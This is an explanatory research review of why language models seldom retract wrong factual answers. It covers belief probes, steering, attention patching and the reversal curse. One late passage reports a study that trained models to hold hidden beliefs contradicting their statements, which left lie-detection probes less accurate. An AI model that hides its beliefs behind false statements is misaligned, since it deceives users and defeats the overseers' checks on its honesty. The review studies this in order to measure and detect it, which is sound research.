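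More importantly, the filter drops errors that the model could not contradict. That is right for a study of retraction, but the recall figures therefore don't apply to all the mistakes a chatbot makes. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), which covers 18 models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, gives a rough idea of how common the relevant errors are. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers given by chat-trained models, the model still put a non-trivial probability on the correct answer when it committed to the wrong one. The share rose with model size.

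Those figures suggest that "knew better" errors are common outside question sets built to find them, and that they make up a growing share of errors as models get larger. The figures are only indirect evidence about refutable errors, because a model can give the right name some probability without being able to say what is wrong with the name it chose, and the reverse is also possible.

People also seldom ask for a writer born in Oran in ordinary use. When they do ask for a name, they often want a paragraph about the person too, which gives the model more chances to contradict itself. To convert the 26% into a rate for everyday conversations, we would need to know how often users ask such questions, how they word them, and how long the replies are.

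### Newer models and longer answers

All four models tested date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Work published in 2026 covers newer systems and longer replies, but it measures related behaviour, so it does not replace the retraction rates above.

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) reports the result closest to a retraction rate. The researchers put 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on mostly obscure topics, to three models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6 27B, which reasons before it answers, and the smaller ALLaM 2 7B. They asked for direct and complete answers. Of the 600 replies, 128 stated a wrong fact and then made at least one further claim that built on it. The researchers removed 17 of these because the model hedged or refused. No model corrected itself in the remaining 111.

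The finding of zero retractions in 111 cases is limited evidence about how often models retract answers they can refute. A reply qualified only if the model had gone on to build on its error, so replies that retracted the error immediately were unlikely to be included. When Sadi and colleagues asked each question again in a separate conversation, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases. This test may understate how many errors the models could recognise, because rejecting a wrong answer takes less knowledge than supplying the right one. Still, most of the errors probably came from a lack of knowledge, which would leave a model with no basis for retracting them. Sadi and colleagues suggest repeating the test on questions that each model answers correctly in isolation.

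In one condition of their study, which resembles a continuation dataset, they cut each reply off at the wrong fact, inserted a different wrong fact, and had the model continue. The model refused to go on with the answer in 12 of the 111 cases, compared with 5 when they inserted the correct fact. The difference could be due to chance, and a model can refuse without saying that the inserted fact is false. Still, the result hints that newer models sometimes refuse to continue from a wrong answer in their own turn.

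In longer replies, an error that the model doesn't retract can lead to more errors. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) split long factual answers into separate claims and checked whether each was supported. In answers by the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model made fewer errors overall, but 29% of its claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, which implies a rate of about half after an unsupported claim.

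One of the models Chakrabarti tested was Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that left 446 WIKIDATA errors unretracted. On a set of questions that call for long answers, about 25% of its claims at the start of a reply lacked support. The fitted rate rose by 80% over the reply, to roughly 46%. Chakrabarti did not count retractions, but the rate would probably rise less if the model regularly caught and withdrew its errors. However, false claims can also become more common because a reply moves from familiar facts to obscure ones. Chakrabarti compared claims within replies that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which controls for differences between easy and hard topics but not for differences between the opening of a biography and its finer details.

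*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a system that prompts a model to reconsider claims in its long answers. Classifiers read the hidden states of Gemma 3 12B as it writes and flag claims that are likely to be false. The system then prompts the model, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. After training, the whole system cut false claims by 58% compared with the original model. Inserting the corrections into the reply while the model was still writing it accounted for 35 points of that reduction, the largest part. Corrections seem to improve what comes after them, which fits the pattern that Chakrabarti found. But because the system identifies the claim and prompts the model to review it, the result provides little evidence of how often the model would retract claims unprompted.

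The available figures for commercial models measure how often errors persist across a conversation. *HalluHard* (2026) counts how many incorrect references from a model's first reply to a research question reappear in its later replies. GPT-5 repeated 5% of them (16 of 299) and GPT-5.2 repeated 20% (34 of 166). With thinking switched on, the figures were 9% and 12.5%. Subtracting these figures from 100% does not give a retraction rate, because a model can stop mentioning a false reference without telling the user that it was false, and the user may already have copied it into a bibliography.

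Frontier models also fail to correct users' errors. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tests eight models, including frontier systems, on routine task requests that contain a factual error, and reports that they suppressed the correction at rates of 19% to 90%. These rates don't measure how often the models retract their own answers, because the error is the user's and the model has a task to complete. They are some evidence, though, that the problem did not end with the small models of 2024.

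Yang and Jia's test can't be repeated unchanged on the newest commercial models that no longer allow prefilling, such as recent Claude models. A researcher would have to wait for the model to make its own mistake and see what it writes next. That would remove the objection that the model never wrote the wrong answer itself, but it would require far more questions, because stronger models probably make fewer errors and reasoning models may discard some of them before answering.

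## Does the model believe its wrong answer while writing it?

Yang and Jia conclude that a model usually does believe its wrong answer while writing it, in a narrow sense of "believe". They trained a classifier to score a model's hidden states just after an answer. Answers that the model went on to retract tended to get low scores, and the score predicted retraction better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When they pushed the hidden states towards those typical of false answers, three models retracted most of their answers, including the correct ones. On this evidence, a model that answers "Hillary Clinton" and stops there is treating her as a good answer at that moment, even though it gives her birthplace as Chicago when asked. However, a different classifier could separate most of Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from its wrong ones, so the model's hidden states seem to hold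 some information about its errors that it does not act on.

### How a belief probe works

A probe is a classifier that reads a model's hidden states. Yang and Jia call their probe's output the model's internal belief, to distinguish the model's assessment of an answer from whether the answer is true.

The probe was trained on 2,400 short factual questions with answers, 800 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SciQ. Half of the answers were correct, and GPT-4-turbo wrote the wrong ones. None of the examples involved a retraction or came from WIKIDATA or CELEBRITY. The probe learned only to tell right answers from wrong ones, so any ability to predict retractions would not come from having been trained on them.

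Yang and Jia gave the model each question and answer and recorded its hidden state after the answer at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, each state is a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained one linear classifier per layer, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the state resembles those that followed correct answers in the classifier's training data. They then applied the classifiers, unchanged, to the continuation datasets.

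For the Clinton example, the score comes from the state at the end of her name, before the model writes another word.

### The score predicts retraction better than correctness

Yang and Jia measured how well the score predicts each outcome with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the score correctly orders a randomly chosen pair of answers, one with the outcome and one without. Suppose the model retracts two answers, with belief scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and keeps three, with scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The retracted answer has the lower score in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Unlike precision, AUROC does not depend on how common retractions are.

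For Llama 3.1 8B, the belief score predicted retraction much better than it predicted correctness, and most of its predictive power emerged in the middle layers. Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo2 7B showed a similar link to retraction on WIKIDATA, but they retracted too few CELEBRITY answers to test the link on that dataset. For Llama 3.1 70B, Yang and Jia trained the probes on 8,000 examples from ten datasets. The score again predicted retraction better than correctness and did moderately well in layers 29 to 35 of 80, but it was less accurate than in the smaller models. They suggest that larger models may mix several features within a layer, which would make each one harder to read.

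Their introduction puts the result more strongly, stating that the probes "cannot distinguish" correct answers from incorrect ones. That cannot be literally true of a score that predicts retraction well, because Llama 3.1 8B is much likelier to retract a wrong answer than a correct one. At its WIKIDATA rates (25.8% and 2.8%), a score that ranked every retracted answer below every kept one, and was otherwise random, would predict correctness with an AUROC of

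0.5 + (0.258 − 0.028) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.61

The model failed to retract 446 wrong answers. If it treats them as true, they should score about as high as the 584 correct answers it kept. The published comparison combines kept and retracted answers, so it only indirectly supports the claim that the model treats these 446 as true.

### Uncertainty does not explain retraction

A model might retract answers simply because it is unsure of them. Yang and Jia tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with three measures of uncertainty.

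One measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it concentrates on one. Averaged over the tokens of an answer, entropy predicted retraction with an AUROC of 0.518. For another measure, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and calculated the share that differed from the answer under test. If four of the five were "Hillary Clinton", that answer's uncertainty would be 0.2. This measure had an AUROC of 0.533. They also measured how varied the five answers were, to see whether some questions prompt more retractions than others, and got an AUROC of 0.505.

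With 172 retractions among 1,202 answers, the AUROC from random guessing would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.02, so none of the three results is clearly different from chance. Five samples give only a coarse measure, and some of the correct answers came from reference data and may never have appeared among the model's samples. Better measures might show a weak link, but these results make a strong one unlikely.

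Kumaran and colleagues found something similar when they asked Gemma 3 27B to check its answers. Among the wrong answers, the probability the model had given to the answer's tokens predicted which ones it would reject no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.481). The confidence it stated in words was a better predictor, at 0.737. So how readily a model produces an answer seems to reveal little about whether it will later reject it. This makes sense if a model can write "Hillary Clinton" because her name often appears near "politician" and "New York", and only then assess whether she fits the question.

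### Pushing the hidden states in either direction

A score can predict retraction without having any influence on it. To test for influence, Yang and Jia changed the hidden states and observed what the model wrote next, a technique called steering. They used the same 2,400 outside examples to calculate a vector for each layer:

v = (average hidden state for correct answers) − (average hidden state for incorrect answers)

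They then changed the hidden state h at the last token of a new answer:

new h = h + αv (positive steering) or new h = h − αv (negative steering)

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Positive steering makes the state more like those that follow correct answers, and negative steering makes it more like those that follow incorrect ones. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B in layers 6 to 14 with α at 1.2. They changed the state only at the answer's last token and let the model write the rest normally.

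The table shows the share of answers that each model retracted. The shares for correct answers are inferred from the published ratios and dataset sizes.

| Model | Questions | Wrong answers, no steering | Wrong answers, negative steering | Wrong answers, positive steering | Correct answers, no steering (inferred) | Correct answers, negative steering (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WIKIDATA | 26% | 93% | 0.7% | 3% | 87% |
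| Llama 3.1 8B | CELEBRITY | 15% | 77% | 3% | 4% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WIKIDATA | 11% | 84% | 1% | 1% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CELEBRITY | 3% | 70% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 84% |
| Olmo2 7B | WIKIDATA | 13% | 76% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 70% |
| Olmo2 7B | CELEBRITY | 1.5% | 74% | 0% | 1% | 77% |

Positive steering, which pushes the model towards "true", cut the number of wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B retracted on WIKIDATA from 155 to 4. Part of this drop came from the model stopping right after the name.

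Negative steering shows that the models can retract far more often than they normally do. In one steered reply, the model wrote that the poet Giannina Braschi was not the answer to a question about Panama City because she was born in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The model already had this fact, and stated it once steering had changed its hidden state.

However, steering did not make the models better at finding errors. Llama 3.1 8B's recall on WIKIDATA rose to 0.93, but its precision fell to 0.52, little better than the 0.50 it would get by retracting everything. It retracted 557 of 601 wrong answers and 523 of 601 correct ones. On CELEBRITY, all three models retracted a larger share of their correct answers than of their wrong ones.

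We would expect this result if retraction depends on the model's assessment at that moment and steering overrides that assessment, whether or not the answer is correct. The result is good evidence that steering influences retraction, but it doesn't show that the model was already aware of its errors and that steering let it express that awareness.

The effect persisted across different wordings of the question. With "Just name one" at the end, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 6% of its wrong answers without steering and 89% with negative steering. Across the three alternative wordings, it retracted between 83% and 89% with negative steering and less than 3% with positive steering. Replacing greedy decoding with sampling made little difference.

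### How specific is the belief direction?

Yang and Jia derived the vector without using any retractions, but they used retractions to choose which layers to steer and how strongly. They tried different settings on ten extra wrong WIKIDATA answers and kept those that were effective and still produced natural text. Stronger settings produced odd phrasing. Steering Llama in layers 0 to 30 made it consistently follow the name with "nor", and doubling the strength for Olmo2 often led to "Nope" or "notwithstanding". The chosen settings also worked on CELEBRITY and on correct answers, so the result is not limited to the ten examples.

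Other directions in the hidden states also affect retraction. Yang and Jia built a vector from Llama's correct and incorrect WIKIDATA answers instead of the outside examples. Pushing towards "incorrect" made the model retract 79% of its wrong WIKIDATA answers and, by the same inference as in the table, 77% of its correct ones. On CELEBRITY the figures were 56% and 42%. They consider the lower recall on CELEBRITY a weakness of this vector, but it was also more selective there than their belief vector, which made the model retract 77% of wrong answers and 83% of correct ones. A weaker push may leave more of the model's normal selectivity intact.

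They built another vector from answers that the model had and had not retracted. It also raised retraction, but about 57% of the resulting WIKIDATA retractions used the awkward possessive form, as in "Hillary Clinton's friend". So the belief vector works better than two reasonable alternatives in some respects. Neither alternative was a random vector of the same size, which would help separate the effect of the vector's direction from the effect of disturbing the model at all.

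### A test on mathematics

The mathematics test shows why such a control matters. Yang and Jia collected 188 solutions to school maths problems in which Llama 3.1 8B reached a wrong answer, and used GPT-4.1 to mark the first wrong token in each. They steered the model at that token and the nine before it, in layers 0 to 18, and let it continue.

Under negative steering, the model reached the right answer in 37.8% of cases (71 of 188). In one problem, Carla has to restart a 200 GB download when it is 40% complete. Without steering, the model calculated the time for the remaining 60%. With negative steering, it began the same mistake, then added that Carla had to restart and used the full 200 GB.

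Positive steering, which should make the model stick to its errors, also led to the right answer in 17.6% of cases (33 of 188). Every solution in the test started out wrong, so any change to the model's path could only help. The 20-point difference between the two directions is therefore a better measure of the effect than the 37.8%. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is notable because the vector was derived from trivia and science questions.

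The test counted correct final answers, not retractions. It also relied on GPT-4.1 to locate the error, and it included no correct solutions, so it cannot show how many of those the same push would make wrong. The results on factual questions suggest the number could be large.

### Information that the model does not use

Yang and Jia conclude that the model treats its wrong answer as true rather than recognising the error without acknowledging it, though another of their results makes this conclusion less clear.

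For an experiment that steered only selected answers, they trained a separate probe to identify answers that were probably wrong. Trained on Llama 3.1 8B's correct and incorrect answers, the probe classified 81.9% of answers of the same kind correctly. Guessing would get about half right if correct and incorrect answers were equally common. So the hidden states must contain information related to the error, even though the belief score captures little of it.

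It is harder to tell what that information is. The probe might detect a conflict between Chicago and New York. It might also have learned which cities and professions the model tends to get wrong, which could predict many errors without using information about the person named. If its training examples included correct answers from the reference data, as the continuation datasets do, it could also have learned to separate answers the model would produce from those it would not. A fairer test would use right and wrong answers to the same question, all written by the model.

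The belief probe's weaker performance on correctness does not prove that the information is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a truth probe can fail even when a linear classifier could recover the truth from the same hidden states. A probe finds one direction that worked on its training examples, and the relevant information may lie along another. Earlier work by Orgad and colleagues, described in Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026), shows that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. They also found that such signals generalise poorly across datasets, which may be why a probe trained on TriviaQA captures so little of the error in a question about New York politicians.

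Information that a probe can read may still have no effect on what the model writes. Kumaran and colleagues showed this in Gemma 3 27B. They scrambled the model's record of its own answer, which destroyed its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones when asked to check them. They then restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring it at the line break after the answer recovered about 74% of the ability. Restoring it at either of two later positions recovered none, even though a probe could also predict the model's verdict from those positions.

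The correctness probe on Llama may be detecting a trace of the error that does not influence retraction. If so, neither of the original explanations is quite right. The part of the hidden states that does influence retraction would represent "Hillary Clinton" much like a correct answer, and training would have to connect the information about the error to that part.

### What does a belief probe measure?

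All of this depends on whether the probe's score measures the model's assessment of truth. A probe trained on true and false statements learns whatever separates them in its training data, which may be something else.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe for LLaMA 30B, an older Meta model, and trained it on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. At one layer, the probe classified 82% of statements about scientific facts correctly. When the researchers negated those statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it got only 37% right, well below chance. After they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts was still only 57%. They conclude that the probe had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth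 in simple sentences, but not truth itself.

Their probes were small neural networks with several layers, while Yang and Jia's are linear classifiers for short answers without negations, so the failure may not carry over. Still, a probe that largely ignores the word "doesn't" could be responding to how strongly the other words are associated. "Hillary Clinton" is strongly associated with "politician" and "New York" because she represented the state in the Senate. A high score for her might reflect that association, in which case it would be misleading to call it a belief.

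*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The uncertainty results for retraction are evidence against the simplest version of that objection, because the three measures based on the model's output probabilities or samples barely predicted retraction. These results don't rule out a broader sense of plausibility that those probabilities don't capture.

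*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises existing probing methods for relying on three flawed assumptions and proposes a probe with more than two categories. Yang and Jia's probe has only two, "correct" and "incorrect". An answer about which the model has no settled assessment still gets a score between them, and the score cannot distinguish it from an answer for which the evidence is evenly balanced.

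### When the truth and the model's verdict disagree

Most of the time, a model accepts its right answers and rejects at least some of its wrong ones, so a probe that tracks the model's verdict on an answer can look like one that tracks whether the answer is correct. To separate the two, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where the model's verdict is wrong. In one example, a model gives 197 as the product of 14 and 14 and, when asked whether this is correct, assigns a probability of 86% to "Yes".

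Lu tested four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on maths problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer to each question, asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed each answer was correct, and used only confident verdicts. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of each answer, before the model had been asked whether it believed the answer.

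One test used the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers, as Yang and Jia did to build their steering vector. If this difference tracks truth, right answers the model rejects should score higher than wrong answers it accepts. But in all eight tests in which Lu built the vector on one subject and applied it to the other, the wrong but accepted answer scored higher in 57% to 87% of pairs.

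Lu then separated the two influences. Let A be the average hidden state for right answers that the model accepts, B for right answers that it rejects, C for wrong answers that it accepts, and D for wrong answers that it rejects. Then

acceptance direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)] ÷ 2

correctness direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)] ÷ 2

The acceptance direction compares accepted answers with rejected ones, separately for right and wrong answers, and averages the results. The correctness direction compares right answers with wrong ones, separately for accepted and rejected answers, and averages those results. The two directions add up to A − D, the difference between right answers that the model accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. A probe trained on cases where the model's verdict matches the truth will therefore mix the two directions.

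Unlike the correctness direction, the acceptance direction carried over between subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, the acceptance direction from the maths problems predicted which film answers the model would accept with an AUROC of 0.82. The correctness direction predicted which ones were right with an AUROC of only 0.22, so it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. Across the eight tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.93 for acceptance and from 0.17 to 0.44 for correctness. The gap remained after Lu adjusted for the probability and length of the answers.

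This supports Yang and Jia's interpretation. They trained their probe on one set of subjects and applied it to others, and Lu found that acceptance, but not correctness, carries over in that situation. Such a probe should give high scores to errors that the model accepts. However, Lu tested only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and did not test steering. Lu also notes that the acceptance signal may reflect commitment to an answer as well as a check of whether it is correct.

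Tran's experiments suggest that at least one model is committed to its wrong answers. Tran trained a probe to predict whether first answers were correct, then tracked its score through the conversation without retraining it. When a user asked Qwen2.5 7B to answer again, 81 of its wrong TriviaQA answers, covering 80 distinct questions, stayed wrong. The probe's score rose for 79 of those questions. The score also rose when the model switched to a correct answer and fell when it switched to a wrong one.

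Part of that rise may be an artefact. The probe was trained on the first answers to the same questions, so it had been fitted to score those wrong answers low, and almost any new hidden state might score higher. Tran repeated the analysis on questions not used to train the probe. The pattern held for Qwen2.5 7B but not for four other models, and the results for Llama 3 8B gave some support once Tran had trimmed its answers. The result is therefore suggestive for Qwen, one of the models Yang and Jia tested, but is not a general finding about language models.

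Probes also do worse on models whose beliefs researchers have set up. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements, and verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, four lie detectors, two of them probes, did better on more capable models. Both probes did much worse on the specially trained models. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. The task is different for a model that does not retract "Hillary Clinton", since it is making a mistake and has no hidden agenda, but the result is a reason not to rely on a probe score alone.

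### Is "belief" the right word?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. Broadly, it should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Of these conditions, Yang and Jia's score best meets the last, because steering the hidden states changes what the model writes. There is also some evidence that the score is uniform, since a vector from outside examples affects both question sets and, to a lesser extent, mathematics.

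Accuracy is harder to judge because the test questions are largely ones that models tend to get wrong, so low accuracy on them doesn't show that the representation is inaccurate in general. Coherence would require the score to be consistent across related statements. If it is high for "Hillary Clinton" as an answer to a request for a politician born in New York City, it should be low for the statement that she was born in Chicago. Testing the answer and the statement in the same model would show whether the hidden states hold two conflicting assessments or one that changes with the question.

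Another approach is to infer beliefs from a model's answers to many questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, treats a model as holding a belief when its answers to related questions are consistent, and reports that larger models pass this check more often. By that standard, a model that always gives Chicago as Clinton's birthplace believes she was born there, and its answer to the New York question contradicts that belief. The probe instead measures how the model treats the name when it appears. The two methods can give different results for the same model and both be right, because consistent answers show what the model can reliably recall, while the probe shows what is affecting its next words.

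## What happens between the answer and the next words?

A model that has just answered "Hillary Clinton" can retract that answer only if it keeps writing. In 74% of WIKIDATA cases, Llama 3.1 8B put a full stop after the name or ended its reply there, which left little room for a retraction. But stopping this way can't be the general explanation, because Qwen2.5 7B did so in only 0.3% of cases and still retracted just 11% of its wrong answers.

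### Stopping at the name

Yang and Jia counted a reply as stopping if the first token after the answer was a full stop or the token that ends a reply. The table shows how often replies stopped without steering, with negative steering (towards "false") and with positive steering (towards "true").

| Model | Questions | No steering | Negative steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WIKIDATA | 74% | 0.2% | 99% |
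| Llama 3.1 8B | CELEBRITY | 60% | 2% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WIKIDATA | 0.3% | 3% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CELEBRITY | 3% | 1% | 81% |
| Olmo2 7B | WIKIDATA | 6% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Olmo2 7B | CELEBRITY | 20% | 0% | 99.9% |

The stopping rates combine right and wrong answers, but they still give a minimum for the share of Llama's failures that stopping accounts for. Llama stopped after 891 of its 1,202 WIKIDATA answers. It retracted 17 of the 601 correct answers. If a reply that stops never contains a retraction, at most 584 stops came after correct answers, so at least 307 came after wrong ones. Llama failed to retract 446 wrong answers, so stopping accounts for at least 69% of those failures, and possibly all of them. The minimum would be a little lower if some replies put a full stop after the name and then objected in a new sentence.

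When Llama did keep writing, it often retracted the answer. On the same assumption, 172 of the 311 WIKIDATA replies that continued past the name contained a retraction (55%), as did 79 of the 327 on CELEBRITY (24%).

Qwen had far more opportunity to retract its errors but did so less often. It ended its response right after the answer in only three of 1,072 WIKIDATA cases, so nearly all of its 476 unretracted errors were followed by more text. Olmo2 7B was similar, stopping after 6% of its answers and leaving 87% of its errors unretracted.

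In Llama, steering changed the stop rate sharply. With negative steering, the model tended to add the person's birthplace or profession instead of stopping. In Qwen, changes in the stop rate don't explain the changes in retraction. Negative steering slightly raised the number of WIKIDATA replies that stopped, from 3 to 29, while the share of wrong answers that Qwen retracted rose from 11% to 84%. With positive steering, 57% of Qwen's replies still continued past the name, yet it retracted only 1% of its wrong answers. Steering must therefore also affect what a model writes when it continues.

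### Making the model continue

To keep the model from stopping, Yang and Jia added "is" to the prefilled text, so the model had to continue from "Hillary Clinton is". Unlike "Wait", a cue that a later section covers, "is" doesn't hint at a mistake.

With "is" added, Llama's recall on WIKIDATA rose from 26% to 57%, or from 155 retracted errors to 345. The model also retracted more correct answers, 73 instead of 17, going by the published ratios. It was less than five times as likely to retract a wrong answer as a correct one, down from about nine times.

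The extra word did not help anywhere else. On CELEBRITY, Llama retracted 59 of its 413 wrong answers with the word and 61 without it. Qwen's retractions fell from 60 to 51 of its 536 wrong answers on WIKIDATA and rose from 29 to 32 of its 1,000 wrong answers on CELEBRITY. Olmo's retractions fell from 83 to 46 of its 630 wrong answers on WIKIDATA and barely changed on CELEBRITY.

The difference may lie in how such sentences usually continue. A sentence that begins "Hillary Clinton is" can easily go on to give her birthplace, but one about an actor is more likely to mention films than parents. A model can also repeat the request, as in "Hillary Clinton is a politician who was born in New York City", which turns a bare wrong answer into a full false statement. If Qwen and Olmo do this more often than Llama, making them continue would not help. Yang and Jia did not break down the continuations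 in this way.

Steering still affected retraction after "is" was added. Negative steering raised Llama's recall from 57% to 97% on WIKIDATA and from 14% to 82% on CELEBRITY. Positive steering lowered its WIKIDATA recall to 32%, still above the 26% it reached with neither steering nor "is". Under positive steering, the model retracted 193 wrong answers and 3 correct ones.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model retracts an answer only when its hidden state marks the answer as false, because positive steering pushed that state towards marking it as true. Perhaps the model just went on to describe the person. If it writes that Clinton is a politician born in Chicago, the judge counts that as a retraction. A similar sentence about a correct answer does not count, because the birthplace matches the question. A model could therefore contradict its own answer without having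 assessed it as wrong.

### What later words take from the answer

Steering changed the hidden state only at the end of the name. With "is" after the name, that change could reach the next word only through attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into the one the model is processing. Each layer has many attention heads. For the current token, a head gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head also computes a value vector for each token from that token's hidden state. Its output is the weighted sum

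output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

where each a is a weight and each v is a value vector. The weights set how much the head takes from each token, and the value vectors are what it takes. Suppose the model is processing "is" and one head gives "Clinton" a weight of 0.3. That head adds 0.3 times the value vector of "Clinton" to its output. Steering could change the 0.3, the vector, or both.

In all three models, negative steering increased the attention weight from the end of the name to the name as a whole by three to four percentage points on average. Positive steering reduced it by about one point or less.

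To find out which change mattered, Yang and Jia used patching. They ran the steered model, saved one component of its computation, and copied that component into the same model running without steering. If the unsteered model then behaves like the steered one, the copied component is enough to produce the effect. In one version they copied the attention weights of the 48 heads whose attention to the answer had changed most, and in another the value vectors of the answer's last token at every layer. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model retracted, always with "is" after the name.

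| Model | Questions | No steering | Steered weights copied | Steered values copied | Full negative steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WIKIDATA | 57% | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CELEBRITY | 14% | 16% | 56% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WIKIDATA | 10% | 9% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CELEBRITY | 3% | 3% | 37% | 76% |
| Olmo2 7B | WIKIDATA | 7% | 7% | 98% | 58% |
| Olmo2 7B | CELEBRITY | 1% | 1% | 96% | 14% |

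Copying the weights made almost no difference. Copying the values reproduced the whole effect of steering for both Llama and Qwen on WIKIDATA, and about 61% of it for Llama and 47% for Qwen on CELEBRITY. When Llama was steered in the positive direction on WIKIDATA, copying the values lowered recall to 33%, compared with 32% for full steering, while copying the weights left it at 57%. So steering seems to work mainly by changing how later words represent "Clinton", and only a little by changing how strongly the name attends to itself.

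However, the comparison favours the values, because Yang and Jia copied them at every layer but copied attention weights in only 48 heads. Those weights also govern only how the end of the name attends to the name, so later words might still need to attend more to the answer before a model retracts it.

Without "is", the values mattered less. Copying them into Llama raised its WIKIDATA recall from 26% to 54%, compared with 93% under full steering. Here the model predicts the next word directly from the hidden state at the end of the name, and full steering changes that state. In the positive direction, copied weights reduced recall to 19%, nearly as far as copied values did (16%), so the weights also have some effect in this setting.

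As with steering in general, the copied values did not make the model better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. With "is" in place, Llama retracted 588 of its 601 wrong WIKIDATA answers and 572 of its 601 correct ones. The value vectors can pass on a signal that an answer is wrong even when it is correct.

Olmo fits this account least well. When "is" followed the name, steering had no effect on Olmo until Yang and Jia raised its strength from 1.5 to 5.0. They infer that at normal strength, steering affects Olmo mainly through its choice of the next token. At the higher strength, copying the values alone produced far more retractions on CELEBRITY than full steering did (96% against 14%), a gap they do not explain. Steering this strong may disrupt the text in other ways, in which case the full-steering figures for Olmo are a poor guide to how it normally works. Olmo also needed steering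 in more layers, 8 to 30, compared with 6 to 14 for Llama and 10 to 18 for Qwen.

### Why the stored birthplace has no effect

Patching shows how a signal that the answer is false can affect the next words, but it does not show why the stored fact about Chicago fails to produce that signal. Older work on how models use stored facts partly explains this failure.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic data so that they could control which facts the models had stored. They then tested four ways of using a fact:

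- **Retrieval** asks for a person's attribute, as in "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
- **Classification** asks for a judgement that depends on the attribute, such as whether a number associated with the person is even or odd.
- **Comparison** asks which of two people has the greater value of some attribute.
- **Inverse search** gives the attribute and asks for the person.

The models were excellent at retrieval. They did poorly on even the simplest classifications and comparisons unless both their training and their answers included written intermediate steps. Their accuracy on inverse search was close to 0% whatever the prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li report the same weaknesses in GPT-4.

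"Name a politician who was born in New York City" is an inverse search, the kind of question these models did worst on. Checking the answer "Hillary Clinton" without writing anything more resembles classification, because the model has to recall her birthplace and compare it with New York while computing a single token. The verification question only requires the model to retrieve her birthplace. This would explain how the same model can give the wrong name, fail to reject it, and still answer "Chicago" when asked where she was born. Yang and Jia draw a similar connection, treating the mismatch between belief scores and stored facts as a sign of this weakness in the hidden states.

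The trouble with inverse search is closely related to the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated with invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how they had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions, paired them at random so that no model could already know the answers, and trained models on the resulting sentences. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. When given a description, a model trained on the name-first sentences was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name.

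Real facts often appear in both orders, so the effect is less absolute outside such experiments. But Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few items appear very often and most appear rarely, so a rarely mentioned fact may never appear in the less common order. They greatly improved performance on reversed questions by training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This might prevent some wrong answers to a question about New York politicians, but it would not by itself make a model more likely to retract those that remain.

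The reversal curse also helps to explain why an error can be easier to detect after the model has made it. To answer, the model must get from New York to the name of someone born there. Once it has written "Hillary Clinton", it can go from the name to a birthplace, which is the direction it handles well. It only has to write "was born in" to retrieve "Chicago".

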